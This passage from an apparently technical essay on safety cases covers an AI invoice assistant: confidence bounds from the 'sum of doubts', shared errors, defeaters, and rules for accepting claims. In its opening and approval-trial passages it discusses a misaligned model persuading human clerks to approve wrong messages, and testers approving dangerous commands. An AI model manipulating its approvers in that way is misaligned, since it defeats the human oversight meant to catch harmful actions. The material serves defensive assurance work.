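Clerk approval is a safeguard only if the assistant cannot persuade a clerk to release the wrong message. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* points out that arguing this requires assuming the testers' attacks are at least as good as the model's, which is hard to justify once the model is about as manipulative as a human expert. The company should reduce its dependence on this assumption by showing the clerk the recipient, the message and the attachments on the approval screen, but not the assistant's reasons for sending them. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation beside its code tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead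 of judging the code independently.

**Expiry date.** With automatic comparison, important changes go unnoticed at an assumed rate of 0.001 a day. To keep the chance of such a change below 2%, the claim has to expire after

−ln(0.98) / 0.001 ≈ 20 days

which gives 26 December. A relevant change or a newly discovered software flaw would end it sooner. Without automatic comparison, the company would have to renew the claim every two days.

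### How much doubt the argument carries

Suppose the auditor has 2% doubt about each sub-claim, meaning a 2% probability that it is false. This doubt is different from any failure rate stated in the sub-claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare confidence in a claim to confidence in a weather forecaster's prediction of sunshine. If such predictions are right 19 times in 20, the 95% measures confidence in the forecast. Similarly, the approval sub-claim might be that staff catch at least 98% of faulty drafts, and the auditor could have 2% doubt that they do.

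If the five sub-claims are together enough to establish the top claim, the top claim can be false only if at least one of them is false. The doubts therefore add up to a limit:

*d*(top) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅ = 5 × 2% = 10%

The 10% limit holds whether or not the five sub-claims are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, and each sub-claim is false in 20 of them. If no two sub-claims are ever false together, at least one is false in 100 of the possibilities, or 10%. Any overlap lowers that number, down to 20 if all five are always false together. Independent sub-claims would give 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this method the "sum of doubts" and confirm that it needs no assumption about dependence. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence among its assumptions.

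The auditor may also doubt that the five sub-claims are enough to support the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby treat their sufficiency as a separate condition with its own doubt, and another 2% for that condition would raise the limit on total doubt to 12%.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a seven-component fragment of a safety case and found that each component needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the method for general use, because it gives very low confidence for long arguments and largely ignores how their parts fit together. They still consider it appropriate in some circumstances, and it suits a short argument like this one, where every sub-claim is necessary.

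**Errors that affect several sub-claims.** The 10% limit is only as reliable as the five figures that go into it. If the platform team had never mentioned the relay on the container's host, that one omission would have undermined four of the five sub-claims. The inventory would have lacked an entry for the relay, the graph would have lacked an edge, nobody would have tested the relay, and the daily comparison would not have covered its settings.

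The overlap itself does not break the limit. The trouble is that an auditor who wrote "2%" beside each of those four sub-claims would have been trusting the same list every time. If there is a 10% chance that the list omits something important, and 2% doubt about each sub-claim even when it doesn't, the total could be as high as

10% + 90% × 10% = 19%

Shared errors do even more harm when the auditor counts on one check to catch what another misses. If two checks fail independently and each overlooks a missing entry 14% of the time, both will overlook it about 2% of the time. If both start from the platform team's list, that figure could be as high as 14%. A scan of the host's open connections would be a better second check than another reading of the list.

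Changes can also affect several sub-claims at once. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, the people who set policy influence the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring, so pressure to work faster can loosen every control at the same time.

The 2% figures are judgements, and the one for approval needs the most support. If staff had a true catch rate below 98%, they would have less than a 2% chance of catching all of 194 faulty drafts in a trial (0.98¹⁹⁴ ≈ 0.02). If they did catch them all, that probability would be a useful guide to the auditor's remaining doubt, although the doubt also depends on what the auditor believed before the trial. The company should not assume that its own staff would pass, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

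### Do safety cases reward paperwork?

Critics have long argued that safety cases give a false sense of security. Engineers use the term *paper safety* for a case that rubber-stamps a decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm how developers think and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

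*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns of confirmation bias, because "building an argument for safety" may encourage motivated reasoning. An employee whose job is to show that the invoice assistant has no unapproved route may stop looking for one as soon as the graph appears to show none.

Clymer replies in the same discussion that most of the value of safety cases will come from clearer thinking. Working on them drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. This is a fair answer to the complaint about paperwork but a weaker one to the complaint about bias, because a clear argument can still be one-sided.

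Barrett and colleagues counter confirmation bias by having people search the argument for *defeaters*, which are doubts that could undermine a claim. The team that writes the case searches first, then colleagues who did not work on it, and then outsiders. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. For the invoice assistant, "a copy of the old token still works" would be a defeater, and the company could resolve it by trying the token. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also tell developers to explore defeaters to guard against this bias.

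Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers were not inclined to confirm that the system was safe. They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out. That comparison is too optimistic for an inventory, because both sides can be unaware of the same relay. An outside challenger needs access to the running system as well as the documents. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' safety claims are accurate.

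Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In their view, its main argument is that a finished system is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but their case also rests on design decisions made throughout development to reduce risk. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to grow out of risk management that starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. By this standard, the company's decision to move the approval check into the mail service supports its argument better than a month without leaks would.

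The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a safety case that only its authors have examined. A single working route refutes the invoice company's claim, so the company could pay an outside tester for every route they find. The tester would then have an incentive to prove the argument wrong.

### When to refuse, ask for more or accept

The amount of doubt an assessor can accept depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two cases in one formula:

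*R* = *P* × *R*(right) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(wrong)

Here *P* is confidence in the argument, and the other terms are the risk if it is right and the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the chance of a leak during the 20 days is 0.1% if the invoice argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Most of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The company might still accept the risk, since a leaked invoice is embarrassing but rarely disastrous.

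The same 90% confidence would be too low for a catastrophic risk. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case limits the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. If the chance were one in 1,000 per year when the argument is wrong, a 10% chance of the argument being wrong would by itself contribute a risk of one in 10,000 per year, which is 1,000 times the limit.

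An assessor could apply the following rules.

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Refuse the claim | Someone knows of a route that violates the policy; a sub-claim rests only on the operator's word; a defeater is unresolved; or the doubt is too great for the possible harm |
| Ask for capability evidence as well | A route is closed only by a software rule or a person's judgement, or the model has changed since its last tests |
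| Accept the claim until a stated date | Every sub-claim has tested evidence, no defeater is open, and a named person accepts the remaining risk |

The auditor may refuse a claim only because it is undecidable, even if the company has not violated its policy. For example, the auditor cannot yet accept the invoice company's claim, because the company has not run the trial of its approval process. The company could start by running the assistant without `send_mail` and letting staff write to suppliers themselves. The argument would then not need the approval sub-claim, and the limit on total doubt would fall from 10% to 8%. If staff later pass the trial and the other evidence still holds, the auditor can accept the claim with `send_mail` switched on, until 26 December.
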